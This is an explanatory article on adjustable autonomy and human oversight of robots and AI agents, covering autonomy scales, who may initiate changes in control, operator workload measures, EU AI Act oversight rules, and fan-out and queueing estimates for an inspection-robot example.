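# Human control over machine autonomy: the workload it puts on operators and ways to reduce it

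## Adjustable autonomy, initiative and operator workload

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a robot or software agent to work at more than one level of independence, with some rule for moving between the levels. Engineers use it where a machine can do part of a job alone but not all of it, as in search and rescue, military vehicles, spaceflight and, more recently, AI agents that write code. The operator is the person who supervises the machine, instructs it or takes over from it.

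In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) describe an operator who controls a robot in a maze-like arena using a laptop, a joypad and a mouse. The screen shows a map, the robot's status and its camera feed. The operator can steer with the joypad, or click a point on the map and let the robot drive there. Human judgement matters most in unstructured, changing surroundings, such as a partly collapsed building. The robot's own navigation is most useful when the operator has another task, such as telling the rest of a rescue team what the camera shows.

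If only the operator can switch between joypad and map, they must both steer the robot and judge whether to keep steering it. The robot stays in its current mode until the operator acts, even when the operator is busy elsewhere. In earlier trials, Chiou and colleagues found that operators switch modes because the situation calls for it, because performance has dropped, or because they tend to return to a mode they prefer. That preference may come as much from trust in the software or a liking for being in control as from the state of the task.

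### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is the share of a task that the machine decides and does itself. It runs from teleoperation, where a person controls the machine directly from a distance, to full autonomy. The most widely cited scale is Thomas Sheridan's, which Goodrich and Schultz set out in *Autonomy*, a chapter of their survey of human-robot interaction. At step 1 of ten the human does everything. At steps 2 to 4 the computer only advises, with a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, so unlike a machine at step 5, it goes ahead if the operator is absent. At step 7 the computer acts first and always reports afterwards. At step 8 it reports only on request, and at step 9 only at its own discretion. At step 10 it ignores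 the human altogether.

Goodrich and Schultz, citing Miller and Parasuraman, say that autonomy scales work best when applied to each subtask separately, and that a single level for the whole system is really an average. For example, a robot might drive itself everywhere but leave every decision about a victim to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues had already divided automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

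A more basic objection is that a single scale assumes every gain in the machine's autonomy reduces the human's role. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, collects criticisms of this assumption. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that more autonomy does not necessarily reduce the need for human control, and that a new autonomous system tends to create new kinds of demanding work for its operators. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for human control and machine capability, so that a system can score high on both.

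Some designs adjust what the person and the machine are able, allowed and required to do, instead of using fixed levels. Each of these can change separately. For example, a drone might be able to fly anywhere, but be allowed to fly alone only over one valley and be required to report every ten minutes. Changing where it is allowed to fly alone changes its autonomy but not its abilities. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of Lin and Goodrich, who limited where an uncrewed aircraft could fly by itself and for how long.

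Sliding autonomy is adjustable autonomy in which control of all or part of a task moves between operator and machine during the work. It differs from a level of autonomy fixed at the start, and from shared control, in which both act at the same time, for instance when software blends its steering with the operator's. Sheridan and Verplank called the alternative to shared control, in which person and computer take turns, traded control.

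### Who may change the level

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) distinguishes an agent's responsibility for a task from its authority to change that responsibility. In its simulated wilderness search, one supervisor oversees 200 robotic searchers. Searchers with high responsibility choose their own areas and move on to new ones when they finish. Searchers with low responsibility sweep the area the supervisor gives them and then wait. In one version of the experiment, only the supervisor can move searchers between these settings, through a menu, so the robots can do nearly all of the searching while one person keeps the authority to change their responsibility.

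A machine that does little of the task can still overrule its operator without permission. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) describes a robot that follows an operator's joystick but blocks any movement towards an obstacle it has detected.

In a human-centred distribution of autonomy, a person decides when and how far the machine acts alone, however much of the work the machine does. Designers choose this for reasons that include safety and distrust of the software, but it has drawbacks. Hardin and Goodrich count the time a searcher stands completely idle, awaiting instructions. In *Formulating layered adjustable autonomy for unmanned aerial vehicles*, Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) list three drawbacks of adjustable autonomy: it constrains the agents, adds to the humans' workload and exposes the system to disturbances. Returning all control to the person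 does not solve the workload problem. In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) write that manual control usually gives good confidence in the system but imposes a high workload.

Initiative is the right to start a change of control. In a human-initiative system, only the operator may change the level of autonomy, though the machine may still advise or request a change. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design by Bush and colleagues in which the robot requests a switch based on its predicted chance of reaching the goal, but the operator can refuse and so keeps authority over the change.

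In a machine-initiative system, only the machine may change the level of autonomy or call in the operator. Doroodgar and colleagues, for example, built a learning algorithm that assigns each task to the robot or the operator, whichever it predicts will be more efficient. The operator no longer has to decide when to switch, but must be available and alert when control returns, perhaps after a long idle period.

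A mixed-initiative system lets either the operator or the software change the level of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues' robot has a mixed-initiative version, in which the operator uses judgement to decide when to switch and the software uses a running measure of performance. In the trial with a physical robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control.

The literature does not use terms such as "adjustable autonomy" consistently. Hardin and Goodrich use "adjustable autonomy" when only the supervisor controls the level of autonomy, and "adaptive autonomy" when only the agent does. *Adjustable autonomy*, a review of 171 papers by Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019), uses the phrase for all systems that transfer control. Of the 42 papers in the review by Reinmund and colleagues, 30 define the idea explicitly, under six different names, and one treats sliding, adaptive and adjustable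 autonomy as synonyms. The phrase "adjustable autonomy" in a title therefore does not show who may change the level.

| Who may change the level | Term by initiative | Hardin and Goodrich | Reinmund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | Human-initiative | Adjustable autonomy | Human initiative |
| Machine only | Machine-initiative | Adaptive autonomy | System initiative |
| Either | Mixed-initiative | Mixed initiative | Mixed initiative |

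### What counts as mixed initiative

Jiang and Arkin tried to settle the meaning of the most contested of these terms. They define an initiative as any controllable element of a mission, from the robot's motion to the choice of goals. Humans and robots take initiatives from each other, or give them up, as opportunities arise during the mission. An initiative is mixed only if every member of the team has the authority to intervene and take it, so it is not mixed if the human can interrupt the robot but the robot cannot interrupt the human.

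They then classify systems along three dimensions. The span of mixed initiative is a count. A mission has three phases, namely setting goals, planning and execution, and each party holds the initiative in some set of them. The span is the size of the overlap between the two sets:

span = |I<sub>human</sub> ∩ I<sub>robot</sub>|

If the human sets the goals and makes the plans while the robot executes them, the overlap is zero and the system is "disjoint". An overlap of one, two or three phases makes the system slightly, mostly or significantly joint, respectively.

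Initiative reasoning capacity is how the robot determines when to take or yield control. A reactive system responds directly to a sensor reading, which suits emergencies. A deliberative system weighs likely costs and benefits using a model of the task, the surroundings or the operator, and a hybrid system does both. Handoff coordination is how control passes between the robot and the operator. They may coordinate explicitly, by a warning or a fixed protocol; implicitly, by anticipating each other; adaptively, by switching between these methods; or not at all. Jiang and Arkin took handoffs seriously partly because errors in passing hospital patients between clinicians have contributed to preventable deaths.

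Of the 16 systems classified under the scheme, half were disjoint, although their designers had called them mixed-initiative. One was MAPGEN, a planner that ground staff used for the Mars Exploration Rovers, in which the user triggered every planning operation. Another was a robot team that explored on its own while an operator could interrupt any robot at any time. Human-centred control was thus common even among systems whose label suggests partnership.

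Jiang and Arkin's scheme leaves some room for interpretation. Chiou and colleagues call their own system mostly joint because the operator and the software share two elements, the driving and the right to change the level of autonomy. But the right to change the level is not one of the scheme's three phases. If only those phases count, the operator and the software share just execution, and the system is slightly joint. That count leaves out the system's most important feature, which is that the software can also change the level.

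### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity, so the same robot can overload a tired novice and leave an expert with time to spare. Each machine adds to the demand through its interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to prepare it to work alone again. Its neglect time is how long it then works acceptably before it needs the operator's attention.

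Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It can fall along with workload, so a lower workload score doesn't prove that the operator is better prepared to take over. An operator who has watched an autonomous robot do nothing unusual for an hour has had little to do and may have lost track of where it is. Reinmund and colleagues note the concern that, under traded control, operators lose situation awareness while inattentive and then struggle to regain control.

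Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants fill in after a trial. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance and frustration, each on a scale that Reinmund and colleagues give as 1 to 20. The ratings measure how hard the work felt, but because participants give them only at the end, they do not show when the operator was overwhelmed.

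Researchers can measure workload from behaviour by giving operators a secondary task alongside the main one. Slower or poorer work on the secondary task suggests that the main task has left less capacity free. Chiou and colleagues had operators mentally rotate three-dimensional objects while they ran the robot. Hardin and Goodrich timed how long objects found by the searchers waited for the supervisor to accept or reject them. When they doubled the irrelevant objects from 200 to 400, the average wait under supervisor-only control rose from 926 to 1,726 simulator steps. The extra load did not significantly affect the main task, finding the missing people, so measuring only that task would have missed it. However, the experiment had just 12 participants, and its searchers could make progress without the supervisor.

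Researchers use secondary tasks to measure an operator's spare capacity, but also to add load on purpose and to test situation awareness, so the results need careful interpretation. Performance on a puzzle about abstract shapes shows how much capacity the operator has left. A wrong answer to a question about the robot's surroundings may mean that the operator had little capacity left or that they had not been following events.

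### From supervisory control to AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank published their ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of undersea vehicles under remote control. They placed supervisory control between direct control and full automation. Under supervisory control, the vehicle runs by itself for periods and a remote operator occasionally intervenes. The term "mixed initiative" is older and comes from another field. According to Jiang and Arkin, Carbonell used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and Kortenkamp and colleagues applied it to human-robot teams in 1997. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Guinn and Horvitz, 1999) presented it as a way to move beyond a public dispute between advocates of total automation and advocates of direct user control.

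Also in 1999, a symposium of the American artificial intelligence association AAAI produced an early definition of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent's level of autonomy is adjusted during operation according to the situation, and either the human or the agent can start the change. Space missions were among the first applications. Dorais and colleagues presented the paper *Adjustable autonomy for human-centered autonomous systems* that year. The definition allowed machines to change their own level of autonomy, but operators in dangerous settings remained more cautious. Chiou and colleagues recount that after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, operators drove the robots by pure teleoperation because they did not trust the robots' autonomous functions.

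The same questions have returned with AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only monitor the agent and use an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort agents by risk, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes them in a compendium of criteria. The levels combine how work is divided between user and agent with who may change that division. An approver, for instance, may set in advance the conditions under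 which the agent must ask, but the agent calls the approver in.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the constant prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 per cent of prompts, which could reflect careless approval or mostly harmless requests. Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer interruptions the default on several plans. Users had already been moving in that direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) describes a company study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more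 often, a pattern close to what Sheridan and Verplank had called supervisory control.

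## Deciding which choices must stay with a person

Approving an action takes an operator's time, and the machine often has to wait. A designer who reserves a decision for a person should therefore know the reason and check whether it still holds.

### Why people keep the authority

Chiou and colleagues give three reasons why robots in disaster response and similar work still have little or no autonomy. The surroundings are unstructured and keep changing. The work needs human abilities, such as judging from incomplete information whether a victim is alive, or talking to someone who is trapped. Industries where mistakes have grave consequences also tend to be conservative and distrust autonomous systems.

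Difficult surroundings become a weaker reason for human control as machines improve, and designers can test whether that reason still applies. A robot that reliably crosses rubble in trials no longer needs a driver on that kind of ground. Better navigation does not remove the need for a person to judge how much risk to take to reach a survivor. Distrust is harder to assess. It may come from bad experience with a machine or from no experience at all, and only evidence about that particular machine can show whether it is justified.

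As Chiou and colleagues recount, distrust kept the robots at Fukushima under pure teleoperation in 2011. Plant workers with only brief training used military-grade robots to look for damage and radiation. They typically drove for many hours in protective suits, sometimes with radiation alarms going off. Teleoperation may have been the right choice, since the robots' autonomous functions might have failed inside the damaged buildings, but it left all the driving to beginners under severe stress. Similar conditions had led to mistakes at the World Trade Center in 2001, where robot operators were short of sleep, and dust or poor lighting limited what the robots' sensors could show.

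More than a decade after the Fukushima accident, operators were still preparing to drive robots there by remote control. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations with some of them, who said the work demanded alertness, adaptability and concentration because of uncertain surroundings, repetitive tasks and communication delays. This evidence is anecdotal, as the review acknowledges, but it suggests a way to divide the work. The review proposes automating the simple, repetitive parts and keeping manual control where conditions require it.

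People also make mistakes, so a decision reserved for a person may still need a check by the machine, such as a warning that the chosen route crosses a closed area. Mercier and colleagues accept that the operator should keep control, but they point out that in most studies the machine carries out the operator's inputs without checking them. Their scheme treats some orders as conflicts to be resolved, including those that are physically unworkable or violate a procedure.

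### Accountability and law

Someone must also answer for what the machine does. Reinmund and colleagues distinguish backward-looking responsibility, accounting for and justifying past actions, from forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to bring about some future state. If control changes hands during a task, an investigator needs a record of who held it at each moment. The operator must also have had a real chance to decide. An operator who had two seconds and one blurred image can hardly justify an approval, and much of the responsibility arguably lies with whoever designed the system that way.

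Official guidance is often too general to settle such questions. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) observes that published guidelines for responsible AI rely heavily on high-level statements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

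Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to intervene, and it does not require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where, with some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other systems, constant approval prompts could cause approval fatigue and so undermine the article's purpose.

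The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved their start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU product-safety law. An inspection robot would count as high-risk only in certain uses, for example if its AI were a safety component in the supply of gas or electricity.

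Some sector rules limit an operator's workload more directly. Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, one person may not act as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time without a waiver. A company that wants one operator to supervise ten drones under these rules therefore needs a waiver, however well the drones fly themselves.

### How many systems leave the decision to people

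The large reviews do not establish that a person decides when the level changes in most systems with adjustable autonomy, though these examples might suggest it. *Adjustable autonomy* covers 171 papers and examines 78 of them in detail, but its abstract does not give the share of systems in which a person makes that decision. Reinmund and colleagues sort designs into human, system and mixed initiative, and Contreras and colleagues make a similar distinction, but neither review counts how many of its papers (42 and 38, respectively) belong to each group.

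Reinmund and colleagues cite three papers as examples of human initiative, four of mixed initiative and nine of designs in which only the system changes the level. Because these papers are illustrations, the counts don't show how common each design is in research, but they don't support the claim that human control predominates.

The selection of papers also affects what a review can show. Reinmund and colleagues included only papers that discuss an architecture or implementation of variable autonomy, and prioritized prominent venues and frequently cited work. A robot driven entirely by remote control, as at Fukushima, falls outside such a review, even though a person makes every decision about its movements. Half of the 28 experiments in the review were in virtual environments, so even an exact share would mostly describe prototypes.

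Chiou and colleagues write that robots used in safety-critical and time-critical work are still mostly teleoperated, but they give no figure. It is reasonable to believe that people hold authority over most robots in disaster response, but this is unproven for adjustable autonomy as a whole.

### Recording each decision

For each of a machine's decisions, a designer can record who can make it, who must authorise it, how soon it must be made, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

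A machine's ability and its authority should be assessed separately. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, treats them as independent, using "self-sufficiency" for the ability to do a task without help and "self-directedness" for freedom from outside control. A robot may be able to turn a valve but not be permitted to, or it may be permitted to choose its own route through a building it cannot map.

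If the operator receives only the robot's summary, with no camera image or data from a second sensor, their approval adds little to the robot's judgement. Someone other than the operator, such as a site manager, may also have to authorise the decision. Reinmund and colleagues found that research on variable autonomy concentrates on operators and neglects other affected groups, such as bystanders and passengers. These groups' wishes may also affect whose agreement should be required.

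The time available for a decision is how long it can wait before the wait does harm, and any delay on the communication link uses up part of that time. Mercier and colleagues note that the link may fail altogether, so a machine must be able to act alone even if people normally direct it. Whether a mistake can be undone depends on its consequences as well as on the machine's movements. For example, a robot can drive back out of a room and still leave behind contamination that its tracks carried in.

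As an illustration, suppose that a tracked robot with an arm inspects a chemical plant that is closed for maintenance, and that its operator currently approves everything except emergency stops. The designer's record might look like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | Who must authorise it | Time available | Can a mistake be undone? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before an obstacle | Robot; the operator's video arrives too late | Nobody | Under a second | Yes | None |
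| Choose a route along mapped corridors | Robot or operator | Nobody | Minutes | Yes | Habit |
| Retake a blurred photograph | Robot or operator | Nobody | Minutes | Yes | Habit |
| Enter an unmapped room | Operator, using the camera and plant drawings | Operator | Minutes | Perhaps not; the robot may get stuck | Required |
| Open a valve to take a sample | Plant staff, who know what the pipe contains | Shift supervisor, under the plant's permit rules | An hour | No | Required |
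| Return to base after losing the radio link | Robot | Operator, before the mission | A minute | Usually | Required in advance |
| Declare a tank safe to refill | Qualified inspector | The inspector | Days | No, once the tank is in use | Required |

This plant's rules don't require the operator to approve a route along a mapped corridor. The robot can choose one itself, and a wrong turn delays it by only a few minutes. The approval prompt may date from the robot's first weeks, when nobody knew how well it navigated. Before removing the prompt, the designer can check the logs for how often operators refused a route and whether the approved routes caused trouble. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show that the prompt is unnecessary, because operators may have approved routes without looking at them.

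Each required approval has a reason that someone can state. The operator must approve entry to an unmapped room because the robot may not get out again, and this reason no longer applies once the robot has a reliable map. The robot needs the shift supervisor's permission to operate the valve. Asking the operator as well would add work but no useful information, since the operator does not know what is in the pipe.

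Which choices must stay with a person also depends on the situation. If maintenance staff enter the plant, a machine that takes a wrong turn in a corridor could injure someone. An operator might then have to approve its routes until the staff leave.

The operator authorises the return to base before the robot sets out, because the robot cannot request permission if the link breaks. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a systematic review, likewise distinguishes human involvement before a robot runs from involvement during the run. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design by Small and colleagues that relies on such prior decisions. People assign a level of autonomy to each segment of a task before work begins, and the robot changes level as it moves between segments. Small and colleagues suggest that this reduces the operator's mental load and lets designers state exactly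 when automation will be in use, which helps with legal and ethical limits. The drawback is that the design is rigid when something unforeseen happens.

Decisions that are urgent and irreversible are the hardest to assign to a person or a machine. Suppose a pipe starts to leak while a robot is turning its valve, and closing the valve within two seconds might stop the leak or burst the pipe. No operator can judge this in time. A qualified person can decide the response in advance, or the designer can prevent the situation, for instance by allowing the robot to touch valves only on drained pipes.

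Removing habitual approvals may also reduce the operator's situation awareness. Mica Endsley, quoted by Reinmund and colleagues, expects this risk to grow as automation becomes more reliable. An operator who no longer approves routes may not know where the robot is when it requests permission to enter an unmapped room, so the request has to include the robot's position, a view of the room and the reason for going in.

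### How people and machines depend on each other

The decision table shows who is in charge of each decision, but not what the others contribute. Johnson and colleagues make a similar objection to most earlier work on autonomy. They argue that function allocation, adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative all concentrate on who performs or controls a task. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from how people and machines rely on each other during shared work, and uses this to decide what the machine should be able to do.

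Part of their argument is against the "substitution myth", Christoffersen and Woods's term for the mistaken idea that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise affecting the system. They cite Stubbs, who found that as a remote rover became more autonomous, its lack of transparency became the main problem.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, without which an activity cannot proceed, from soft ones, which can help but are not essential. A robot entering a room has a hard dependency on the door if there is only one, and a soft dependency on each door if there are two. Information that would change what someone does, such as a warning or a message that a colleague is running late, also creates a soft dependency. Any dependency also requires monitoring. For example, someone who needs a lift must watch its doors or listen for the bell.

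Soft dependencies are easy to lose when a designer removes an approval. The inspection robot does not need permission to choose a corridor, but the operator may know that one has flooded since the robot made its map. The approval prompt gave the operator a chance to say so. If the operator has no other way to pass on such information, removing the prompt saves waiting time but the robot may drive into the water. A button for marking a corridor as blocked would solve this without making the robot wait for an answer.

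The experimental evidence in the paper is thin. In a pilot study, twelve people worked in teams of two to eight to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of their communication was updates on progress or block locations, although they could have finished the task without sharing the locations. Progress updates came to dominate as the order became more complex. But all the players were human, so the study shows what people do when they depend on each other and does not test whether a robot designed for such exchanges performs better. Johnson and colleagues say that it is too early for firm conclusions.

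They also cite a finding by James Allen from work with planning software. A typical system supported only one kind of interaction, adding a new course of action, but this accounted for less than a quarter of the interactions. Much of the rest was summarising, clarifying and discussing how to solve the problem. This supports the claim that assigning tasks is only part of working together, though it concerns planning and not the control of a robot.

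Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the argument into an interdependence table in a later paper with the same main title, *Coactive Design*. The designer breaks the work into small activities and lists the abilities that each one needs. Colours in the table show whether each possible performer can do the activity alone and reliably, can do it alone but less than perfectly, needs help, or cannot do it. Further columns show whether the other parties could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, must help, or cannot help.

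A simplified version for the inspection robot, with words instead of colours, might look like this:

| Activity | If the robot does it | How the operator can help | If the operator does it | How the robot can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive along a mapped corridor | Reliable alone | Saves time by reporting blocked corridors | Sometimes hits the walls | Makes driving safer by stopping before a collision |
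| Read a corroded gauge | Sometimes wrong | Makes readings more reliable by checking them | Needs help | Must position the camera |
| Judge whether an unmapped floor is safe | Cannot do it | Cannot help enough for the robot to decide | Needs help | Must supply images and measurements |

The interdependence table shows that the operator cannot read the gauge unless the robot positions its camera, and that the robot can use the operator's help even where it drives reliably alone. A simple division of tasks, with the operator reading the gauge and the robot driving the corridor, would miss both points. The designer can use the table to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. To read the gauge, for example, the operator needs a live image and a way to ask for a different angle.

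Filling in such a table takes time and may not be worthwhile for a simple machine. Johnson and colleagues say their approach is meant for more demanding roles, such as carers and co-workers, not for today's teleoperated systems or machines that still struggle with basic autonomy. A robot that only follows a fixed corridor and takes photographs may need little more than the decision table.

One argument for keeping levels of autonomy is that they give regulators, manufacturers and users a shared vocabulary, as the widely used SAE J3016 standard does for road vehicles. Its scale runs from level 0, where a person drives, to level 5, where the automation drives under any conditions. Reinmund and colleagues also consider levels useful for understanding how machines vary, though they recommend more specific control modes for actual designs.

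A few named modes can also help an operator who needs to know quickly what the machine may do. The inspection robot's screen might show only "manual", "mapped areas" and "stopped". The design documents would still record that in "mapped areas" mode the robot chooses its own route, the operator can mark a corridor as blocked, and opening a valve requires the shift supervisor's permission.

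## Estimating the operator's load and the machines' waiting time

A designer can use neglect time and interaction time to estimate how much of the operator's time an approval in the decision table takes and how long the machine waits for it.

### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a robot's effectiveness takes to decline to the lowest acceptable level after its operator turns away. The designer chooses that level. For a simple robot that drives straight until something blocks it, neglect time is roughly the time to the next turn or obstacle. More obstacles shorten it, so a neglect time from an empty corridor does not apply to a cluttered one.

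Interaction time covers more than pressing buttons. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and then give the command. In each cycle of neglect and interaction, a robot takes up this share of the operator's time:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out, the estimated number of robots that one operator can handle, is the inverse of that share:

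fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "+ 1" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the original robot works unattended, and the 1 is the original robot.

Suppose the chemical plant buys more inspection robots, each of which works for 90 seconds and then needs the operator for 15 seconds. Fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7. With perfect timing, the operator spends 15 seconds of every 105 on each robot, and six robots work while the operator deals with the seventh.

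Suppose the plant still has the operator approve routes out of habit, so that each robot stops halfway through its 90 seconds and waits for permission. Each approval also takes the operator 15 seconds. The neglect time falls to 45 seconds and fan-out to 45/15 + 1 = 4. The operator can handle three fewer robots because of this one rule, even though the robots are as capable as before.

A better screen could also recover the lost capacity with the approval still in place. If it cut every interaction to 7.5 seconds, fan-out would return to 7. Making the robot more autonomous can also help, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time and interaction time affect each other. For example, a robot that took its instructions as statements in formal logic might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect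 time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. But it may get less done, so designers should never judge a robot by fan-out alone.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. Crandall and colleagues state that the robots must be identical and independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. The operator must deal with one robot at a time, and no two robots can need attention at once. An operator with as many robots as the fan-out allows is also busy for the entire shift.

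For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A robot that can work alone for 40 seconds fails this test if the operator must also attend to three others that need 15 seconds each.

### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat the original fan-out as the limit for a perfect system, in which people cause no delays. They add the machine's waiting time to the denominator:

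fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time has two parts. A machine may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The time the operator spends working out what to do is already part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell still assume that the vehicles are identical and independent, and they intend the result as an upper limit on the number a person could control, not an exact prediction.

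They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four planning displays. The simplest display was a table of times. The most automated display armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, which corresponds to step 6 on Sheridan's scale.

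The longest delays came from problems that the operators had not noticed, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 for queues. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 per cent even with the most automated display, which should have left the operator little to do.

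To reduce workload, one display highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule, lost track of the drones and let long queues build up, which made the drones wait longer.

The percentages are rough because three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, which would include someone who was thinking without touching the mouse. But unnoticed problems took up so much more time than queues that correcting a fairly large error of this kind would still leave them ahead of queues.

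### Five robots and one operator

The revised formula includes a waiting time but no way to calculate it. A designer can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate the part of that time that comes from queues. Engineers already apply the theory to supervisory control, as in Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

Suppose the operator supervises five inspection robots and answers them in the order they call. Neglect times average 90 seconds and interaction times average 15 seconds. Both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. A robot does no useful work while it waits or while the operator deals with it.

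The calculation starts with the probability that a given number of robots need the operator, counting the one the operator is handling and any that are waiting. Over a long shift, this number rises from one to two, for instance, as often as it falls from two to one. It rises at a rate of (robots still working) / (neglect time) and falls at 1 / (interaction time). The probability of each number is therefore the probability of the number one below it, multiplied by the number of robots still working at that lower number and by the ratio of interaction time to neglect time.

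That ratio is 15/90, or 1/6, without the approval and 15/45, or 1/3, with it. Without the approval, if "no robots" has a weight of 1, "one robot" has a weight of 5 × 1/6 = 0.833, "two robots" has 0.833 × 4 × 1/6 = 0.556, and so on. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

| Robots that need the operator | Weight without approval | Probability | Weight with approval | Probability |
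|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.0% | 1 | 11.0% |
| 1 | 0.833 | 30.0% | 1.667 | 18.3% |
| 2 | 0.556 | 20.0% | 2.222 | 24.5% |
| 3 | 0.278 | 10.0% | 2.222 | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.093 | 3.3% | 1.481 | 16.3% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.6% | 0.494 | 5.4% |
| Total | 2.775 | | 9.086 | |

The operator is free only when no robot needs attention. Without the approval, that is 36 per cent of the time, so utilisation, the share of working time the operator spends on the machines, is about 64 per cent. Each interaction takes 15 seconds, so the operator completes one every 15/0.64 = 23.4 seconds. With five robots, each robot gets a turn every 117 seconds. In that time it works for 90 seconds, spends 15 with the operator and waits for about 12. Each robot therefore works 90/117, or 77 per cent, of the time.

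With the approval, the operator is busy 89 per cent of the time and completes an interaction every 16.9 seconds. Each robot gets a turn every 84 seconds. In that time it works for 45 seconds, spends 15 with the operator and waits for 24, so it works 53 per cent of the time.

The table provides a separate check on these percentages. Five robots are working when none needs the operator, four when one does, and so on. Weighting these numbers by their probabilities gives an average of 3.84 working robots without the approval and 2.67 with it, which are again 77 and 53 per cent of five. With the approval, the plant loses more than one robot's work, and the operator is much busier.

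Cummings and Mitchell's revised fan-out formula can also include these waits. A 12-second wait gives a fan-out of 4.3 instead of 7, and a 24-second wait gives 2.1 instead of 4. These estimates are conservative because a queued robot waits while the operator works on another, so the formula counts the same operator time twice.

### How busy an operator should be

Cummings and Mitchell report that operators perform significantly worse when busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They cite three earlier studies for this, one by Cummings and Guerlain, and did not look for the limit in their own experiment. Repeating the queue calculation for other team sizes shows what such a limit would mean at the plant.

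| Robots | Operator busy, without approval | Average wait | Operator busy, with approval | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 5 s | 65% | 9 s |
| 4 | 53% | 8 s | 79% | 16 s |
| 5 | 64% | 12 s | 89% | 24 s |
| 6 | 74% | 17 s | 95% | 35 s |
| 7 | 81% | 24 s | 98% | 47 s |

An operator could supervise five robots without the approval but only three with it. Both numbers are below the simple fan-outs of 7 and 4, partly because the limit leaves the operator some spare time and partly because requests coincide. With seven robots and no approval, a robot waits 24 seconds on average even though the operator is free 19 per cent of the time. Several robots may call at once and then none for a minute, and the operator cannot use that minute to handle requests that have not yet arrived.

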